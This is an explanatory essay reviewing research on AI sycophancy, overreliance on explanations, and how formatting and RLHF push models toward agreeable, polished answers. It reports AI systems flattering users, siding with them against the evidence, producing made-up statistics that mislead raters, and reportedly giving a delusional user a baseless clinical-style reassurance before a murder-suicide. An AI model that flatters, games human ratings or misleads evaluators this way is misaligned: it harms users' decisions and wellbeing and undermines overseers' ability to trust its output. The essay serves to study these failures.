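| None | 35% | 57% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 34 minutes |
| Menu chat | 60% | 23% | 52 minutes |
| Menu chat about the user's own reasons | 52% | 26% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 chat | 48% | 11% | 62 minutes |

All four kinds of explanation made people more likely to give up a correct answer when the AI was wrong. The menu chats were not significantly worse than the dashboard, so putting explanations into a conversation was not enough to increase overreliance. The GPT-4 chat was significantly worse than the dashboard. It let people ask questions in their own words but also rewrote the explanations in fluent prose, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes. He and colleagues added this version as a follow-up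 outside their registered plan, so its result is more tentative.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, which got between 62 and 67 per cent of the applications right. People would have done better by always following the AI. The GPT-4 group spent nearly three times as long on the study as the group without explanations.

He et al. suggest that interactive explanations create an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people feel they understand something better than they do. The GPT-4 group was the worst of the four at identifying which facts about the applicants had influenced the AI. Trust ratings would not have revealed this problem. The paper's abstract reports higher trust with chat than with the dashboard, but the differences were not significant, and the GPT-4 group tended to report less trust than the other groups with explanations.

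### From political opinions to a business plan

Researchers have tested dialogue mostly on politics, and the results may not apply to judgements of a person's own work. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) shows that the effect of dialogue depends heavily on the situation. In this field experiment, 3,160 Americans used a custom chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one version of the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

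The stealth version moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. One reason for the small effect is that 40 per cent of the people assigned to the stealth version never encountered the topic. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60 per cent, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations for them. A few passing remarks therefore had much less effect than a sustained argument.

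Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of chatbots, because people rarely start the conversations in which chatbots are most persuasive. That reason does not apply to a founder who asks an AI to judge a business plan, since the founder has chosen the topic and wants to hear the arguments. In this respect, the founder's request is closer to the openly persuasive conversation than to the eight weeks of stealth persuasion.

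The size of the effect could still be very different. The founder has more at stake than someone paid to discuss a policy, and can check claims about the plan more easily than claims about the market. The political findings about large numbers of facts therefore probably apply best to the AI's claims about the market.

Another difference is that researchers in the political experiments told the models which position to defend. An AI judging a business plan usually has no such instruction, so it may withdraw a correct criticism when the founder objects that friends have promised to buy the product.

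## Flattering and groundless assessments

Sycophancy can affect an AI system's verdict, through unearned agreement, or its manner, through unearned praise. A system that withdraws a correct criticism of a business plan because the founder objects has changed its verdict as well as its manner. "What a sharp plan! It has no evidence of demand, though" adds flattery to a sound verdict. "The assumptions about demand appear adequate" contains no praise, but the verdict is flattering if the plan offers no evidence of demand.

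The praise in the first message is a presentation cue, because an editor could delete it without changing the judgement. Changing the tone of the second message would not repair it. A system can also flatter using only true statements, by listing six of the plan's strengths and one of its weaknesses when it could have found six of each.

Agreement is sycophantic only if the facts don't support it, and the founder's plan may be good. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the work the same and changing what the user says about it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini this way on arguments, mathematical work and poems. Another model then judged which of two pieces of feedback on the same work was more positive. Excluding ties, the feedback was more positive in 94.7 per cent of comparisons when the user claimed to like the work, 79.5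 per cent when the user claimed to have written it, and 2.2 per cent when the user claimed to dislike it.

A founder who says they wrote the plan may therefore get a kinder assessment than one who says someone else wrote it. The test measured how positive the feedback was overall, so the difference could be in the wording, the verdict or both.

### How often models take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 language models affirmed what users had done or planned to do, counting only answers that took a clear position. On 3,027 requests for general advice, the models affirmed the user far more often than human advisers, who did so 39 per cent of the time. The second set of messages was 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers asked whether they were in the wrong, and whose readers had decided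 that they were. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these cases. In a third set, which described harmful actions such as faking a supervisor's signature, they endorsed 47 per cent of the actions.

The paper's main figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often" than people did, seems to be a gap in percentage points, averaged over the first two sets. On general advice the gap was 48 points, which would put the models at about 87 per cent, more than twice the human rate. On the Reddit posts the human rate was zero, because the researchers had chosen posts that readers condemned, so a relative increase can't be calculated.

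The rates for the general requests count only answers that took a clear position. The median model did so on only 885 of the 3,027 requests, so the 87 per cent does not describe a typical answer. Every poster in the Reddit set was in the wrong, so a model that was simply bad at judging conflicts would also side with many of them.

Naveed and Fain used a test that is less open to this objection. They described 1,591 conflicts to GPT-5.4-mini twice, once from each side. In 24.6 per cent of the conflicts, the model cleared the narrator of blame both times. This share rose to 62.7 per cent when they instructed the model to put agreement first, and fell to 19.4 per cent when they instructed it to put accuracy first. Perhaps neither person was at fault in some of these conflicts.

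An AI's verdict can flatter a user in neutral language. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), the models in Cheng and colleagues' study rarely told users outright that they were right, and tended to use neutral, academic language. One user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The answer began "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" and went on to describe an interest in what the relationship was like apart from money. A reader who has learned to discount compliments might not discount this answer, because it contains no obvious compliment.

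Newer models still favour the option the user is leaning towards. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. Every model gave, on average, more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance showed no clear trend after 2024.

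### Verdicts on a personal conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in one of four Reddit conflicts and read a reply that affirmed or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, they recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards they rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were with the affirming version.

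| Experiment | Participants | What else varied | In the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict | 804 | Warm or neutral style | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict | 801 | "AI" or "human" label | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | Nothing | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 50 per cent of those who had received affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others.

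The warm style used informal, emotional language, while the neutral style was machine-like. The verdict moved participants' ratings of the conflict by one or two points on a seven-point scale. Neither the style nor the label had a detectable effect on these ratings, alone or in combination with the verdict. People who believed that a person had written the reply trusted it more and thought it better, but they were no more influenced by it. In the flood-budget experiment, differences in trust and tone also did not predict what people decided.

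Participants also rated affirming replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, and in the live chat affirmation made them 13 per cent more willing to use the same system again. A company that judged its models by user ratings would therefore have a reason to keep them agreeable.

However, every participant received either approval or disapproval from the AI, and none thought about the conflict without it. The gap could therefore come from approval making people surer of themselves, criticism making them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues report that they had no neutral version because readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. In the live chat, nobody independently judged who was at fault either, so some participants may have been in the right, and the disapproving chatbot would have been the misleading one for them.

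### Perceived objectivity

People might guard against a flattering verdict if they could see that it was biased. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, affirmation had a stronger effect on participants who rated the AI adviser as more objective, meaning more impartial. Those ratings were not randomly assigned, so participants may instead have rated the adviser as objective because they liked its verdict.

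Stanford also reports that participants described the affirming and disapproving systems as objective at the same rate, and infers that they could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable. That inference is shaky because, in an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that only 7 and 8 per cent of participants' written comments in the two conditions mentioned objectivity. The other comments do not show what their writers thought about it.

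Better evidence comes from politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, and *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes their designs. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their view, one that questioned it, or one with no special instructions, while a comparison group chatted about cats and dogs. The second covered abortion, immigration and healthcare. People saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both to take a side.

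Someone who is confident about gun control has some reason to think that a system that disagrees is less reliable. But a founder who reasoned the same way about a plan they were sure of would treat every favourable assessment as fair and every unfavourable one as prejudiced, so no assessment could correct a mistake.

Conversations with the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The validating chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues tested validation and facts separately by having some chatbots agree or disagree without offering facts and others supply facts for one side. The one-sided facts explained the changes in attitude, while validation explained how much people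 enjoyed the conversation. For the founder, the praise that opens an assessment may therefore matter less than which facts about the market follow it.

### Agreement with and without compliments

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) tested the effects of flattering words and agreement separately. They had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Half the chatbots began with a balanced overview and then adapted to the user's opinion, giving only the benefits to supporters and only the risks to sceptics. The others kept presenting both sides. Within each half, some chatbots praised the user's points and some kept a neutral, professional tone.

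Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, using statements about whether it was insincere or pretending to please. With a neutral tone, the adaptive chatbot scored 4.09 out of 7 and the balanced one 3.71. With compliments, the adaptive chatbot scored lower than the balanced one, at 3.55 against 4.03. One participant compared the complimentary, adaptive version to a "yes man". Another, who had talked to the neutral, adaptive version, thought it had agreed with him because his arguments were good.

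Sun and Wang conclude that agreeing with users raises trust when the tone is neutral and lowers it when the tone is complimentary. Their direct evidence is about authenticity, and it is only moderately strong (p = 0.033). They inferred the effect on trust from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable, in this case authenticity. This can't rule out that people who trusted the chatbot for some other reason also rated it as authentic. Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary versions 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral versions 4.81.

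Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies increased trust in the adviser's integrity, but by less when the style was warm. The interval for that difference only just excluded zero. If the pattern is real, removing compliments from a sycophantic system could make its verdicts more believable without making them more accurate.

Attitudes towards driverless cars did not change significantly overall. Among people who started with a clear opinion, 72.9 per cent of those who talked to the neutral, adaptive chatbot kept or strengthened it, compared with 57.1 per cent for the neutral, balanced one. The paper reports no significance test for these figures, which include people whose opinions did not change at all.

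### A sycophantic adviser that moderated decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann found the opposite of what most researchers expected. They gave each of 1,510 Americans ten decisions from a set of 30 in economics and related fields, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to invest money, and how much tax somebody owes. For each decision, participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding.

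The chatbot was measurably sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62 per cent favoured the participant's leaning, and it flattered people more than it criticised them in all 30 tasks. If people took this at face value, those leaning in opposite directions should have ended up further apart. The researchers measured this as

$$\text{change in gap} = (\text{effect on those leaning up}) - (\text{effect on those leaning down})$$

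where "up" might mean giving the stranger a substantial amount. The chatbot lowered the choices of people leaning up by 0.113 standard deviations and raised the choices of people leaning down by 0.103. The gap therefore shrank by 0.216, or about a fifth of what it was without AI. Of 249 experts whom the researchers surveyed, 82.3 per cent had predicted that it would grow, although the survey may have encouraged this answer by drawing attention to sycophancy.

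The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though in many of them the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The shrinkage did not depend on the task having a right answer, since moral and subjective decisions showed much the same pattern. On tasks that did have a right answer, people's accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

For some decisions, the researchers instructed the chatbot to help people feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards, which raised the share of supporting considerations to 77 per cent. This version had no detectable effect on the gap compared with no AI, so the added sycophancy had cancelled the moderating effect. The share of supporting considerations best predicted the size of the effect, followed by agreement and then flattery.

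The participants also rated the more sycophantic version as slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They may like some validation, as Cheng and colleagues' participants did, but not want more and more of it.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a chatbot to be biased in their favour and correct for it. Suppose the founder knows that an AI system usually finds about six strengths for every four weaknesses, whatever the plan. The founder then learns nothing new from an assessment with six strengths and four weaknesses, but can take five of each as a bad sign. The gap shrank more for people who used AI at least weekly, which supports this explanation because they should know better what to expect. But regular users may differ from others in many ways, and the researchers did not test the explanation directly.

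### Four versions of one chatbot

Naveed and Fain compared an ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with three versions they had instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer to factual questions, the objective version ended with the right answer 81.9 per cent of the time, the ordinary one 59.6 per cent and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7 per cent.

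Two hundred people then discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. They gave the objective version the lowest ratings. It averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one on any of these measures. The instructions changed tone and agreement together, so people may have disliked the way the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

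People changed their opinion about equally often with each version, in 35.7 to 38.9 per cent of discussions. This measure counts moves in any direction, though, and the directions may have differed between versions. Opinions became stronger in 19.0 per cent of discussions with the objective version and in 26.4 to 28.3 per cent with the others, but the paper reports no statistical test of this difference. People lost confidence in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6 per cent with the ordinary one.

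A second study, with 198 people, comes closer to the founder's situation because participants sought feedback on their own work. They drafted two emails, one complaining about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and then consulted one of the four versions at least twice before revising. The objective version led people to add about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others. But an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails, and based on the estimates, any difference is unlikely to be more than about 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

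A short email is an easy test, though. The chatbots had instructions to comment on grammar, clarity and whether the draft covered the required points, and even a flattering assistant can point out a missing order number. A business plan can have a flaw that makes every other improvement pointless, and an assistant that avoids mentioning it would do much more harm.

### How agreeable evidence misleads a rational person

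Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that a sycophantic system can mislead people who don't want flattery and who reason correctly from what they see. Their argument uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence.

A person sees some initial evidence $d_0$ and gives each possible hypothesis $h$ a probability, $p(h \mid d_0)$. They pick one hypothesis, $h^*$, with a chance equal to its probability, and tell the AI about it. An unbiased system would ignore $h^*$ and supply a new example, $d_1$, drawn from the way the world really is. The person would update as follows:

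$$p(h \mid d_0, d_1) \propto p(d_1 \mid h)\, p(h \mid d_0)$$

With enough examples, they would settle on the hypothesis closest to the truth. A sycophantic system instead draws $d_1$ from the examples that would be typical if $h^*$ were true. The person doesn't know this and updates in the same way. Averaged over the hypotheses people might pick and the examples they might see, their new belief in any $h$ is

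$$\sum_{d_1} \frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\,p(h' \mid d_0)} \sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\,p(h^* \mid d_0)$$

The sum in the denominator equals the sum over $h^*$, so they cancel. The probabilities of all the possible examples add up to 1, so people's average belief after the conversation is $p(h \mid d_0)$, the belief they started with.

Suppose many founders each think there is a 70 per cent chance that demand for their product is strong, when it is really weak. A customer comment is positive 80 per cent of the time if demand is strong and 40 per cent of the time if it is weak. Seven in ten founders tell the AI that they expect strong demand, and it shows each of them a comment with an 80 per cent chance of being positive. Their average belief in strong demand rises to about 75 per cent. The other three in ten expect weak demand and see a comment with a 40 per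 cent chance of being positive, so their average falls to about 59 per cent. The average across all the founders is still 70 per cent, whereas comments from randomly chosen real customers would have lowered it to about 59 per cent.

Each further such comment pushes the founders closer to certainty about whatever they first told the AI. The group average stays the same only because some founders named the less likely hypothesis. If all of them had named the one they thought more likely, the average would have risen to 75 per cent, away from the truth.

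Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle from 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, they stated a hypothesis, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. If someone guessed "increases by two", the sequence 8, 10, 12 would confirm the guess and 2, 8, 14 would disconfirm it, though both fit the true rule.

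| Chatbot's behaviour | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences that confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot behaved much like the version that the researchers had instructed to confirm people's guesses. A fifth version had instructions to praise people's thinking but none about which sequences to show, and 11.8 per cent of the people who used it found the rule. That is about six more people than with the ordinary chatbot, which could be chance, but there is no sign that praise made people less likely to find the rule. The choice of examples seems to have made it harder to find.

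The large gap between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot came from an exploratory comparison. People were also more likely to leave before the final confidence rating when the sequences were random (16.1 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for confirming sequences), which makes the confidence figures less reliable. People solving a number puzzle have only the examples as evidence, whereas the founder can ring a customer.

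### What could reconcile the results

The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical chatbot with no chatbot. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, the gap between opposite-leaning people was 0.18 standard deviations wider than with the ordinary version, which is the direction expected from Cheng and colleagues' results. A more sycophantic adviser can therefore be worse than a less sycophantic one, even if a mildly sycophantic adviser is better than none.

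The amount of independent information matters too. In the economic decisions, the chatbot could contribute facts and calculations that participants lacked, and 38 per cent of the considerations it raised still went against them. In a quarrel with a friend, a chatbot has only the user's account. In Batista and Griffiths' model, a fully sycophantic system bases every example on the user's own guess, so it adds no independent information, and even a user who recognised this could only ignore it.

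The two theories also differ on whether people notice the slant. Batista and Griffiths assume that people take the examples as a fair sample, while Conlon and Schwardmann assume that experienced users know what slant to expect and allow for it. Both could be right about different situations. Regular users may learn to expect a friendly opening and a list of strengths, but the slant is harder to spot in a selection of market facts or a neutral paragraph about "a genuine desire".

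Finally, stated intentions may change more easily than decisions. Cheng and colleagues asked people how willing they were to apologise but did not check whether they did apologise to the real person. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed behaviour when incentives were attached. A more conclusive experiment would have people discuss their own conflicts or work, include a group without AI, and record what they did afterwards.

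A business plan falls between these cases. The AI can check the arithmetic and compare the market with others, but it has little beyond what the founder has written to judge whether the founder is the right person to run the company.

### Statements that fit almost anyone

A sycophantic assessment exaggerates the evidence or uses it selectively. People can also find assessments convincing when there is no evidence behind them. The Barnum effect is the tendency to accept a vague, general description of oneself as accurate and personal.

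For *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 of his students a questionnaire about their interests and ambitions. A week later, he handed each of them a personality sketch with their name on it. The students did not know that every sketch contained the same 13 statements, mostly from an astrology book, including "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you". They rated how well the sketch described their basic characteristics on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average was about 4.3. On average, they marked about ten of the 13 statements as true.

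Many of the students were probably right about the individual statements, since most people do want to be liked. But they were wrong to treat the fit as evidence that the test worked, and all but one rated the questionnaire itself at 4 or 5. A statement that is true of nine people in ten will usually seem accurate whether or not the test measures anything. Forer had no comparison group, so his demonstration can't show how much the name on the page or the authority of a psychology lecturer raised the ratings.

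An AI assessment of a business plan can work in the same way. "The idea is promising, but success will depend on execution" fits almost every plan, but adding the company's name makes it look as if the AI has read this one carefully. A score of 7.8 next to the comment may have no more basis. The founder could submit a very different plan and see whether the assessment changes.

In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), Lee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave 238 people fictitious predictions about their own investment behaviour, supposedly based on AI, astrology or personality psychology. People who believed the AI predictions also tended to believe the other two kinds. Belief in the AI predictions was stronger among people with paranormal beliefs and among those with positive attitudes to AI. The study found no evidence that people with a more analytical style of thinking were less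 likely to believe the predictions.

These are correlations, and some people may be more agreeable when they fill in questionnaires. The experiment also dates from 2024, and attitudes to AI have changed since. Its participants had a reason to believe the predictions, because the researchers presented them as real. Anyone who asks a chatbot for a psychological profile and gets a page of confident findings has the same reason to believe them.

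### The "cognitive profile"

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that month in *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* that he had spent months talking to ChatGPT about his belief that people were plotting against him, and had posted videos of many of the conversations. When he asked for an assessment of his mental state, ChatGPT reportedly produced a "cognitive profile" that put his risk of delusion near zero.

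In December 2025, Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's delusions and helped direct them at his mother. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it would review the claims.

The score had no sound basis, whatever its effect on him. Whether a belief is a delusion depends partly on facts outside the conversation, such as whether anyone is plotting against the person. A clinician can interview the patient, speak to relatives and look for other signs of illness. A chatbot that relies on the user's account, and has already accepted much of it, cannot independently check whether that account is true. Presenting the score under a clinical heading, with a risk level, makes it look as if he had been examined.

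A single case cannot show what that format caused. Soelberg had a history of mental illness, and the profile was a small part of a very long series of conversations that are only partly public. Nobody knows whether he would have acted differently if ChatGPT had given the same reassurance in an ordinary sentence, or had declined to assess him and urged him to see a doctor.

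## Whether presentation is evidence of quality

A founder who finds an AI's verdict more convincing because it comes with headings and sources may seem to be making a mistake. The argument for this view is short:

1. Presentation has no bearing on whether a judgement is true.
2. People give presentation weight when they decide what to believe.
3. Giving weight to something that has no bearing on the truth is a mistake.
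4. So people who let presentation sway them are making a mistake.

Experiments partly support the claim that people give presentation weight. Padding raised experts' ratings of peer reviews, and reference links raised trust in AI answers, but plain charts and human-like faces had little effect. The claim that presentation has no bearing on truth is weaker. Headings can't make a verdict correct, but they are evidence that it is correct if they appear more often with correct verdicts than with incorrect ones. Similarly, a queue outside a restaurant is some reason to expect a good meal, even though it doesn't improve the cooking.

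### Effort as evidence of care

Sources, precise figures and a careful layout take effort for a person to produce. An analyst who only skimmed the plan would still have to find ten relevant market studies to cite, or invent them and risk exposure. Sourced reports should therefore come from careful analysts more often than from careless ones. Economists call this kind of cue a costly signal.

Bayes' rule gives the strength of this evidence. The figures here are illustrative and do not come from any study. Suppose half of all assessments are careful, and that 80 per cent of careful assessments and 20 per cent of careless ones arrive as sourced reports. The probability that a sourced report is careful is then

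$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

A founder who ignored the format would stay at 0.5 and throw away useful information.

Now suppose a language model writes the assessments. Half of them are still careful, but the model presents 95 per cent of the careful ones and 95 per cent of the others as sourced reports. Because the two rates are equal, the probability that a sourced report is careful is 0.5. A founder who keeps using the rule that worked for human analysts still puts it at 0.8.

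| Who wrote the assessment | Careful ones with sources | Careless ones with sources | Chance that a sourced report is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |
| The model | 95% | 95% | 0.50 |
| Equally likely to be either | 87.5% | 57.5% | 0.60 |

The last row applies to a founder who can't tell who wrote the report. In that case, the model's easily produced reports make the format less informative for everyone, and a careful human analyst gets less credit for finding real sources.

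The old rule also makes the founder too harsh on unsourced assessments. One from a person has only a 0.2 chance of being careful, but one from this model has a 0.5 chance, the same as the model's sourced assessments.

The founder may overestimate the chance that the verdict is right by less than 30 points, because accuracy depends only partly on care. If careful verdicts are right 90 per cent of the time and careless ones 60 per cent, the founder will think the sourced verdict has an 84 per cent chance of being right, when the true chance is 75 per cent.

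### When the habit is reasonable

The same habit can therefore be sound with one source and unsound with another. A founder who has spent years reading analysts' reports has good reason for the habit and may have no way of knowing that it fails for a chatbot. Their belief is inaccurate but not careless. It becomes harder to defend once they have seen the chatbot attach ten citations to every answer, good or bad.

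Most experiments on presentation hold the judgement constant and vary its delivery at random, which deliberately breaks any link between delivery and quality. This makes the results harder to interpret, because participants who trust the version with sources more may be applying a rule that works well outside the laboratory. The finding that made-up references raised trust as much as valid ones shows that people can exploit this rule, but not that readers would do better without it.

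Raters' preference for padded peer reviews is harder to excuse. They had the full text, and someone who has read a review can learn little more about its quality from its length. Some raters may have skimmed the reviews and been misled by using length as a sign of quality.

Cues from an AI can also be informative when they take no effort to produce, as long as they correlate with accuracy. If the model in the example gave sources for only 60 per cent of its careless assessments, a sourced report would have a 0.61 probability of being careful. Stated confidence is useful under the same condition, which is why calibration matters. The founder needs to know how often this system produces the cue when it is wrong.

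### What training on human ratings rewards

Language models can easily produce headings and precise-looking figures, so a weak answer can look as good as a strong one. Training may also push models towards answers that look good. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters like a feature for its own sake, the language model can score higher by including it.

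Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In a simplified version of their model, a share $p$ of the answers before training agree with a user's mistake, and the reward model scores each of them $d$ points higher than an answer that corrects it. If $\beta$ is how hard training pushes towards high scores, the share that agrees after training is

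$$\frac{p\,e^{\beta d}}{p\,e^{\beta d} + (1-p)}$$

When $p$ is 0.3 and $d$ is 1, the share rises to 54 per cent if $\beta$ is 1 and 76 per cent if $\beta$ is 2. A modest preference in the ratings can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. If the model almost never agrees with mistakes before training, there is little for training to amplify. The mathematics applies to any feature of an answer, so $p$ could also be the share of answers with bold headings.

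Shapira and colleagues then checked how often publicly available reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When they generated more replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Training on ratings therefore pushes towards the truth in many cases, but towards agreement with the user's mistake in a large minority.

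### Length and bold text in votes

Public voting sites show what raters like. Users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the votes produce a ranking. LMSYS (2024), which ran Chatbot Arena, published a version of its ranking that adjusted for length, headings, bold text and lists. LMArena's later analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, found a coefficient of 0.238 for length, about eight times the next largest formatting coefficient, 0.029 for headings. Answers with a positive tone also did better.

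Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 votes between pairs of AI answers on Compar:IA, a French government site. After adjustment for other formatting and for which models wrote the answers, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19 per cent higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 54 per cent. Adjusting for length and language as well reduced the increase in odds from 19 to 11 per cent. Greater length was associated with 8.3 per cent higher odds.

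These votes do not show whether users were responding to the formatting or to something that came with it, since better models may also organise their answers better. Zilinskas and colleagues reasoned that if formatting were only a bias, removing its influence should bring the ranking closer to tests of ability. The adjustment moved some models a long way, including one from Mistral that fell from third to 24th, but it did not bring the ranking closer to the tests. The ranking's correlation with a broad index of ability fell from 0.717 to 0.703, and its correlations with the six other tests they compared also fell, though every difference could be due to chance. The tests cover subjects such as mathematics and programming, so they may miss much of what makes an everyday answer good.

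Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. It was associated with 30 per cent higher odds of winning when people voted after a single question, and 7 per cent higher odds when they voted after several. Perhaps people rely less on visible cues when they have more content to judge. But users chose whether to continue, so those who did may have differed from the rest or asked different kinds of question.

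Outside these sites, the preference for length can be small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that people's chosen answers were only slightly longer than those they rejected, and that length, sentiment and politeness each had limited influence. But even a small preference may matter once models are trained on it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF dramatically amplified a slight preference for length in the ratings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes models of human preference that also favour lists, even where prose would suit the answer better.

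Developers have tried to correct for length, with mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a length bias in every reward model it tested, but several newer ones penalised long answers and could prefer a short wrong answer to a longer correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias redirects training towards others. A model that is no longer rewarded for length might be rewarded for confident phrasing instead, so readers can't assume that a concise answer comes from a system without such biases.

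### Wrong answers that raters accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether this training misleads people. The experiment used two small models that are now long out of date. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

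In a study by Wen and colleagues, people approved the models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often after RLHF, but the output was barely more correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted also rose, from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent for programs. For story questions, which were tested with two reward models, it rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with one and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

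These figures may greatly exaggerate the usual effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in roughly 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. They accept that the general risk is real.

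The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about RLHF on questions with checkable answers. It may be more informative about tasks where neither the model nor the rater can find out what is true. Predicting whether customers will want a new product is closer to that than answering a question about a story everyone can read. But this is a guess, because, when Chandna and colleagues cut the stories short again with the newer model, its accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as its reward rose.

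### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model too flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

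Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly" off. The company released it anyway, because its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Asking users whether they liked the model was a poor way to catch sycophancy, since people often rate sycophantic answers highly. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for it at the time. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

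This is OpenAI's explanation of its own mistake, and the company has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the new reward from that of the other changes. But the explanation fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that training produces more sycophancy when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. Users who give a thumbs-up are rating answers to their own questions. A founder, for example, would be rating an assessment of their own plan, while a paid rater has no stake in the plan.

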